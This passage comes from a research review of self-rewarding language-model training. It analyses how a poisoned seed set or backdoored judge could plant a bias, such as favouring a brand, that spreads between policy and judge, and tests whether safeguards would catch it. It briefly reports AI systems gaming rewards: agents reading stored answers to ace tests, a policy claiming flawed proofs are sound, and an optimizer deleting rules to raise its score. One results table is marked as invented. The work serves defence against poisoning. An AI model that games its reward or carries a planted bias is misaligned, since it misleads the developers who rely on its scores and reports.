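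This is compatible with RLER's success because the two ensembles do different things. RLER combines answers that its models reached separately, while Zhou's judges all evaluate an answer they didn't write, and a plausible answer can mislead all of them.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. When the prompt only told the judge to solve the problem first, it still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring a written answer reduced this to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the proposed answer. A judge that answers independently passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so the rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate, which was about 7% here.

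A variant that hid the proposed answer entirely also worked as a training reward. In three runs, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers and stopped the scores from inflating, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

Having the judge commit to its own solution first also depends on a judge that can solve the problem. When Zhou used judges to select the best of 16 programs, this step reduced the inflation from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Zhou's result also assumes that the policy and the judge make largely independent errors. If poisoning plants a bias that makes one model produce the same wrong answer in both roles, the judge's answer will match the policy's and the mistake will pass.

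### How developers use self-judging

Several recent models have trained partly on their own judgments. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model that ranks its own responses to open-ended prompts. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy also serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to generate and judge responses together. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, alternate between training a model to check mathematical proofs and training it to write them. Each system keeps some outside signal, so none is a closed loop.

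| Report | How policy and judge are related | Outside signals |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | one model compares its own responses in pairs | preference data at the start, human-written scoring criteria, and tasks with checkable answers that keep updating the judge |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | the policy is also the judge, with joint training | a small set of human annotations, data with scoring criteria, and rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to check |
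| Shao and colleagues | each role starts from weights that the other helped to train | expert scores for proofs and for the judge's analyses, later replaced by automatic labels with expert quality checks |

Kimi K2 has the most continuous outside signal. Throughout training, the judge is updated using responses to problems with checkable answers, and the developers expect the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks such as creative writing. These updates should counteract the reward for confident mistakes on maths and code. They may have little effect on a planted preference for a brand or a political slant, because such a preference could leave the judging of checkable answers unchanged. The method's description includes no test of either effect.

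DeepSeek-V4 comes closest to Yuan and colleagues' arrangement, because joint training lets a bias pass directly between policy and judge. DeepSeek claims "highly robust scoring" with few human annotations, but its account of the method gives no measurements of the judge during training. The self-judged reinforcement learning takes place in separate specialist models, and DeepSeek then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of them. A bias in one specialist would have to survive the imitation stage to reach the final model.

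Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a judge to predict those scores and list the flaws it found. The judge could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing flaws to justify it, so they also trained a meta-judge on expert ratings of the judge's analyses. With the meta-judge added, the average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-judge itself gave those ratings. The meta-judge in meta-rewarding, whose preferences became extreme after one round, had no expert ratings to learn from.

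The policy starts from the judge's weights, but another copy of the judge scores its work. Shao and colleagues had found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge could easily find flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

provided the response has the right format. If the judge gives a proof 0 and the policy claims it is perfect, the policy earns nothing. If it correctly explains the flaws, it earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. These incentives depend entirely on the judge. If a planted bias makes the judge give a flawed proof full marks, the policy earns the maximum by claiming that the proof is sound.

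Automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two iterations. The judge analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-judge checked any flaws the judge reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough valid analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. The developers sent uncertain cases to experts or discarded them, and report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

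Repeated analysis helps when a judge misses a flaw only some of the time. If it detects the flaw in 20% of analyses, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it about 97% of the time. A judge with a planted blind spot might miss the flaw in all 16, and the flawed proof would then enter the next judge's training data with a perfect score. Experts could catch this only if they happened to check such proofs.

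In some designs, the policy does only part of the judging. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* uses the same Qwen3-8B weights to write the responses and the scoring criteria, but a smaller frozen model to assign the scores. Training cannot make that scorer more generous, but a poisoned policy could still write criteria that favour the attacker's feature, and a clean scorer would then apply them.

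## Checks and safeguards, and which planted biases each would miss

A safeguard added to a self-rewarding loop helps against a planted bias only if it draws on something the bias has not affected, such as an uncorrupted judge, label or set of weights. Researchers designed most of the safeguards below to handle noisy judging or ordinary drift. Tong and colleagues tested defences against a planted judging bias, but outside a loop, so the claims below about planted biases inside a loop are inferences.

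### Comparing a judge with its predecessor

A self-rewarding loop makes the judge pick a best and a worst response even when all the candidates are about equally good. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the previous round's judge to detect these arbitrary choices. The current and previous judges rank the same five responses, and training relies less on the labels when the rankings differ.

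These judges write no verdicts, because models of about 7 billion parameters proved poor at it. The reward is instead how much more probable a response has become since the original model $\pi_0$:

$$r_t(x, y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

For each prompt $j$, Kendall's $\tau_j$ is the share of response pairs that the two judges put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Averaging over $n$ prompts gives a consistency rate $C$, which sets the weights in the loss:

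$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{\tau_j + 1}{2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the responses the current judge ranks highest and lowest, and the second term trains on the same pair with its label reversed. Five responses form ten pairs. If the judges agree on the order of eight pairs for every prompt, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. Training then stops widening the gap between $y^+$ and $y^-$ once the model's implied probability of preferring $y^+$ reaches 0.8, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening it.

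The algorithm applies one average $C$ to every pair in a round, so it does not single out the pairs on which the judges disagree. If a planted bias affects 5% of prompts and cuts agreement on them from 0.9 to 0.5, $C$ falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, and the biased labels count almost as much as before.

Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem, but only for the procedure without the consistency term. Each round first picks the labels that give the current model the lowest loss, then trains the model to lower the loss on those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must converge. But the labels with the lowest loss are the ones the model already prefers, so the theorem applies equally to a model with a planted preference. The proof also treats the loss as one fixed function, although each round samples new responses.

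The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions with a small Llama-3 model.

| Stage | Standard loop | CREAM | Pairs that successive CREAM models ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seed data | 80.2% | 80.2% | – |
| Round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 39% or 73% |
| Round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 92% |
| Round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | 87% |
| Round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | 89% |
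| Round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | 81% |

CREAM largely prevented the collapse. With the weaker Llama-2, the standard loop's score fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM's rose to 50.5%. The paper gives two different agreement figures for the first round. If training used the lower figure as $C$, the reversed labels outweighed the original ones in that round.

Agreement between the judges did not mean they were right. Successive models ordered up to 92% of pairs the same way, yet ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%. The two figures come from different data, but if they held for the same pairs, both judges would be wrong on at least 22% of them.

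Whether CREAM would reduce a planted bias depends on where the bias entered. If it was already in the downloaded model's probabilities, subtracting $\log \pi_0$ in the reward would cancel much of it. The consistency check does not provide this protection.

A bias in the seed data would not cancel, because the original model was not trained on those data. In the first round, the earlier judge is that original model, so its ranking might differ from the biased one. But it ranks by plain log-probability, so the two rankings would also differ for other reasons. From the second round on, both judges' training includes the poisoned seed data. A bias they share makes their rankings more alike, which raises $C$ and gives the biased labels more weight in training.

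Replacing the earlier judge with an outside reward model would avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues tried this for one round, using a reward model that also had access to correct answers. Average accuracy was about 1.3 points higher than with the earlier judge for Llama-2 and about the same for Llama-3. An outside model might disagree with a planted bias, but the single average would still spread the correction over every pair.

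They also tried ensembles of three judges trained at different learning rates. Like RLER's copies, these judges all start from one model, so they would share a bias already planted in it.

### Two judges inside the same model

A DPO-trained model can judge a pair of responses by writing a verdict, or its probabilities can imply one through the log-ratio in the DPO loss. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a standard loop on Mistral-7B and found that the two verdicts disagreed on 48–52% of pairs in every round, about as often as expected by chance.

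Their remedy trains the two judges to agree. Let $P$ be the preference between two responses implied by the model's probabilities, and $Q$ the preference in its written judgment, averaged over two prompt wordings and both orders of the responses. At each training step, the method adds the loss

$$\mathbb{1}(P > 0.7)\,[\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, \bar P) + H(Q)\,] + \mathbb{1}(Q > 0.7)\,[\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar Q) + H(P)\,]$$

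KL measures how far one preference is from the other, $H$ measures uncertainty, and a bar marks the preference that training holds fixed as a target. Each $\mathbb{1}$ includes its term only when the target gives one of the two responses a probability above 0.7. A separate filter then limits DPO training to pairs where both judges pick the same winner.

| Stage | Standard loop, Mistral-7B | With consistency training, Mistral-7B | Standard loop, Mistral-7B-Instruct | With consistency training, Mistral-7B-Instruct |
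|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| Round 1 | 12.6% | 14.5% | 26.7% | 28.8% |
| Round 2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 24.8% | 34.8% |
| Round 3 | 10.7% | 24.9% | 24.0% | 35.0% |

Several changes contributed to the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. Removing the consistency loss from the third round on Mistral-7B lowered the win rate from 24.9% to 22.7%, and removing the filter and its updated labels lowered it to 22.4%.

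If a planted bias affected only one of the two judges, they would disagree on some pairs, and the filter would keep those pairs out of DPO. This could happen if poisoned judging examples made the written verdict favour a brand without making the policy more likely to name it.

The consistency loss could undo this protection, because it also applies to pairs that the filter rejects. Suppose the written judge gives the branded answer a preference of 0.9 and the model's probabilities imply 0.45. Only the written judge is confident enough to act as a target. The active term simplifies to

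$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar Q) + H(P) = -\sum P \log \bar Q$$

which is lowest when $P$ puts all its weight on the branded answer. The loss would therefore train the policy towards the brand, and the disagreement would disappear because the second judge had acquired the bias. Nobody has tested this, but it follows directly from the formula. A bias that began in the model's probabilities could spread to the written verdict in the same way.

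If the attacker has already biased both judges, the affected pairs pass the filter from the start. Two agreeing judges can let a feature spread, as happened with answer length when Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B. They added a length penalty only in the third round. Over the first two, average length grew from 953 to 1,753 characters with the agreement check, compared with 965 to 1,125 in the standard loop. Many of the longer answers were probably better, since the length-controlled win rate also rose, but the agreement check did not hold length down.

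### Keeping old responses as a contrast

The Temporal Self-Rewarding method of Wang and colleagues, a different team from CREAM's, uses the original model's worst responses as the rejected ones when they score lowest. Without the temporary extra model, using these old responses raised Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval win rate to 29.1% after four rounds, compared with 19.7% for the standard loop. The full method's advantage varied between models. With Qwen2.5-7B, its best win rate was 35.9%, compared with 18.1% for the standard loop, but with Llama-3.1-70B it was 33.7%, compared with 32.9%.

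The current model still judges every response, including those the old model writes. If the judge favours a brand that the old model rarely mentioned, the old model's responses don't get the extra score and tend to be rejected.

The method could therefore remove one of the few natural limits on a planted bias. Suppose 95% of the current model's responses name the brand, compared with 5% of the original model's, and all the responses are otherwise equally good. With seven responses per prompt, a standard loop could pair a response that names the brand with one that doesn't for only 30% of prompts. Adding seven responses from the original model would make such a pair available for nearly every prompt. Training would keep pushing the policy towards the brand long after the standard loop had nearly run out of these pairs.

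The temporary model could speed this up. It trains on the first set of pairs and then supplies chosen responses for the second set. The same judge scores both sets, so each round takes two steps towards whatever the judge favours.

The method is less dangerous if the starting model already tends to name the brand. If 90% of its responses do, all seven old responses will name the brand for 48% of prompts, leaving no unbranded one to reject. Using a saved clean model to score the responses would be a stronger safeguard than using the original model to write some of them.

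### Restarting and merging

In Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped traits from growing, but this helps only if that model is clean. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the original model could be the one from before or after seed training. Restarting after seed training would keep a bias planted in the seed data, and restarting before it would mean training on the poisoned data again. A restart also leaves the labels unchanged, so pairs that a biased judge has already labelled would teach the new copy the same preference.

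Merging changes the weights directly. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of two poisoned judges from the same base model, one that scores single answers and one that compares two answers. With full attacker access and a rare-word trigger, the share of the attacker's answers that received a 5 fell from 93.8% to zero. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers rose from 45.0% to 53.8%.

The average scores are less reassuring. The next table compares merging with further fine-tuning on clean data.

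| Attacker's access | Clean judge | Poisoned judge | After clean fine-tuning | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 | 2.33 | 2.46 | 2.38 |
| Partial | 1.35 | 2.96 | 1.49 | 1.60 |
| Full | 1.51 | 4.90 | 2.79 | 1.62 |

Neither defence removed the score inflation from minimal access. The attack success rate does not show this because it counts only perfect scores, which the minimal attack rarely produced. In a self-rewarding loop, raising a score by one point can decide which response wins, even if the score stays below 5. The minimal attack is also the closest match to poison that could pass Yuan and colleagues' filter on the seed judging examples.

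It isn't clear why averaging two poisoned judges works so well. Tong and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging a poisoned model with a clean one dilutes the backdoor, but here neither model was clean. One possibility is that the two backdoors changed different weights, because one judge writes a score and the other names a winner. If $\theta_0$ is the base model and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the changes from fine-tuning, the merged weights are

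$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_A + u_B)$$

Averaging the weights of two judges halves any change found in only one of them, but changes that both share keep their full size, as does anything already in the base model $\theta_0$. Merging two successive rounds of one loop would therefore offer little protection, because the later model inherits most of the earlier one's changes. Merging two judges trained separately on different data would be more promising, as long as the base model is clean.

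Tong and colleagues merged once, tested on 80 prompts and did no further training. In the growing case of the two-variable model, the biases grow by about 5% per round. If merging halved the biases of both policy and judge after every round, they would instead shrink by nearly half per round. This assumes that the developer has a clean model to merge with each time, which a developer with a poisoned loop may not have.

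### Outside labels can be wrong too

An outside anchor is not affected by a bias in the shared weights, but it can have errors of its own. *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, September 2026), a field report, describes loops in which one language model rewrites an agent's prompt and another grades the agent's work. The reference labels for checking contracts came from human reviewers, but the program that imported their reviews marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing, even when the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules.

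One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, and the judge marked this as a false alarm because it contradicted the label. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's measured score rose even though the agent had become worse at the task.

The bad label was an accident, and the loop changed a prompt rather than a model's weights. An attacker who could alter the imported labels could probably get the same result deliberately. Damage to a prompt would be easier to find and reverse, because a developer can see that a rule is missing and restore it. A self-rewarding loop would spread the change across the model's weights, where nobody could spot it by reading them.

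The same report recommends several checks that no language model can overrule. The acceptance procedure applies an edit only if it passes both mechanical checks and a model's review, and keeps it only if the measured pass rate does not fall. Over about 50 iterations, the mechanical checks and tests rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of them because performance dropped. But the accuracy of the pass rate depends on the labels, so this procedure would keep the deletion of the tax rules.

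Wahi also sets aside test cases that the optimizer never sees. On the largest set, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which is some evidence that the improvement was general. Most of the other sets had only four to eight held-out cases. Testing on held-out cases would not rule out a planted bias if the same corrupted labels covered both the training and held-out cases.

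Another check is to include "canary" cases that no agent can pass honestly. In one early run, agents read stored answers and scored 47 out of 47, including a case whose reference answer was nonsense. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1%. A canary can reveal that an agent has seen the answers, but a judge can favour a brand without seeing them, so it could fail every canary, as an honest agent would, and still be biased.

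Wahi rewrote a code-quality judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to reference scores for 54 software projects, but this did little. Four rounds of changes to the scoring guide or its checking steps did not raise exact agreement above the initial 46.3%. Requiring the judge to explain itself before scoring raised agreement to 51.9%, only three more projects than with the starting guide. Telling a biased judge to ignore brands may therefore not be enough, although Wahi's judge had ordinary flaws rather than planted ones.

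### Fresh items correct luck, not bias

The highest-scoring of those six versions of the judge may be the best, or it may have been lucky on those 54 projects. The winning prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set. Another model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54, so even the full set was only partly independent of model judgment.

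An October 2026 study of this selection noise, also in prompt optimization, reports that an audit on 64 new items corrected a loop's inflated estimate of its own gains. To see why new items help, suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the loop tests each on its own 64 items. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the best of the ten will score about 79% on average. If that prompt is then tested on new items, its expected score is 70%.

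If the same poisoned judge scores fresh items, it will give the new answers the same undeserved bonus. Clean human labels would avoid this, but a small sample could still miss a rare feature. If the feature appears in 1% of items, a random sample of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none.

### An audit with matched pairs

A developer who suspects that a particular feature biases the judge can test for it with pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. An unbiased judge should score both answers in a pair equally. This correct result follows from how people build the pairs, which the loop cannot change, so the developer doesn't have to trust any judge.

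Take the suspicion that a judge favours one brand of running shoe. Before training starts, the developer would set up the audit as follows.

1. Collect 200 prompts about running shoes and keep them out of training.
2. Write one answer to each prompt that names the suspected brand and a copy that names a competitor instead. Have people confirm that the swap does not make either answer less accurate or useful.
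3. Choose answers that deserve about 3 out of 5, so that a bonus has room to appear.
4. After every round, have that round's judge score each answer three times, with the same scoring guide and settings that the loop uses. Save the model as well, so that later tests can go back to it.
5. Sample 1,000 answers from the same round's policy on a fixed set of prompts, and record how many name the brand.
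6. Repeat all of this on an unpoisoned loop, if one is available.

If $y_i^+$ names the suspected brand and $y_i^-$ the competitor, the judge's gap in round $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{200}\sum_i \big[J_t(x_i, y_i^+) - J_t(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

where $J_t$ is the average of the three scores. A judge that becomes more generous to every answer leaves the gap unchanged. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 points. The audit should therefore detect a half-point bonus easily but could miss one of a tenth of a point.

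The following results are invented.

| Round | Judge's gap, suspect loop | Judge's gap, clean loop | Answers naming the brand, suspect loop | Answers naming the brand, clean loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 19% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 24% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 26% | 5% |

By round 4, the two judges' gaps differ by 0.04 points, well within the margin of error, but the suspect policy names the brand about five times as often as the clean one. Testing only the final judge would therefore suggest that the bias had disappeared, while a record of only the policy's answers would show that the brand naming had spread but not that the judge was biased at the start.

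If the gap stays at half a point and the policy never uses the brand name, the judge is biased but has had no answers containing the name to favor. If the name spreads even though the judge shows no gap in any round, it may be appearing in better answers, as the keyword did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

A judge may squeeze its scores into a narrow range, as the one in meta-rewarding did. The gap in points would then shrink even if the bias decided just as many pairs, so the developer should also record how often the branded answer scores higher. The results could also be distorted if the policy's style drifts away from that of the original test answers. In one of Kim and Choi's set-ups, the judge's preference affected scores only after the policy's responses had changed. To help with this, the developer could build some new pairs each round from the policy's latest answers, and keep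 the original pairs so that the rounds stay comparable.

The audit cannot find a trigger that nobody suspects, because someone has to decide which feature to swap or insert. Suppose the judge favours the brand only when the prompt contains an unusual phrase. Unless that phrase appears in one of the 200 prompts, the judge scores the two answers in every pair alike and appears unbiased. The policy's answers would also look normal, because nothing in the fixed prompts triggers the bias.

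Searching for the trigger quickly becomes impractical. Testing one feature takes 1,200 scores per checkpoint, so testing 50,000 single words would take 60 million. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about 2,500 harmless words would also be flagged. The trigger could also be a pair of words, and those 50,000 words form 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Or it could be a writing style or sentence structure, which no word list covers.
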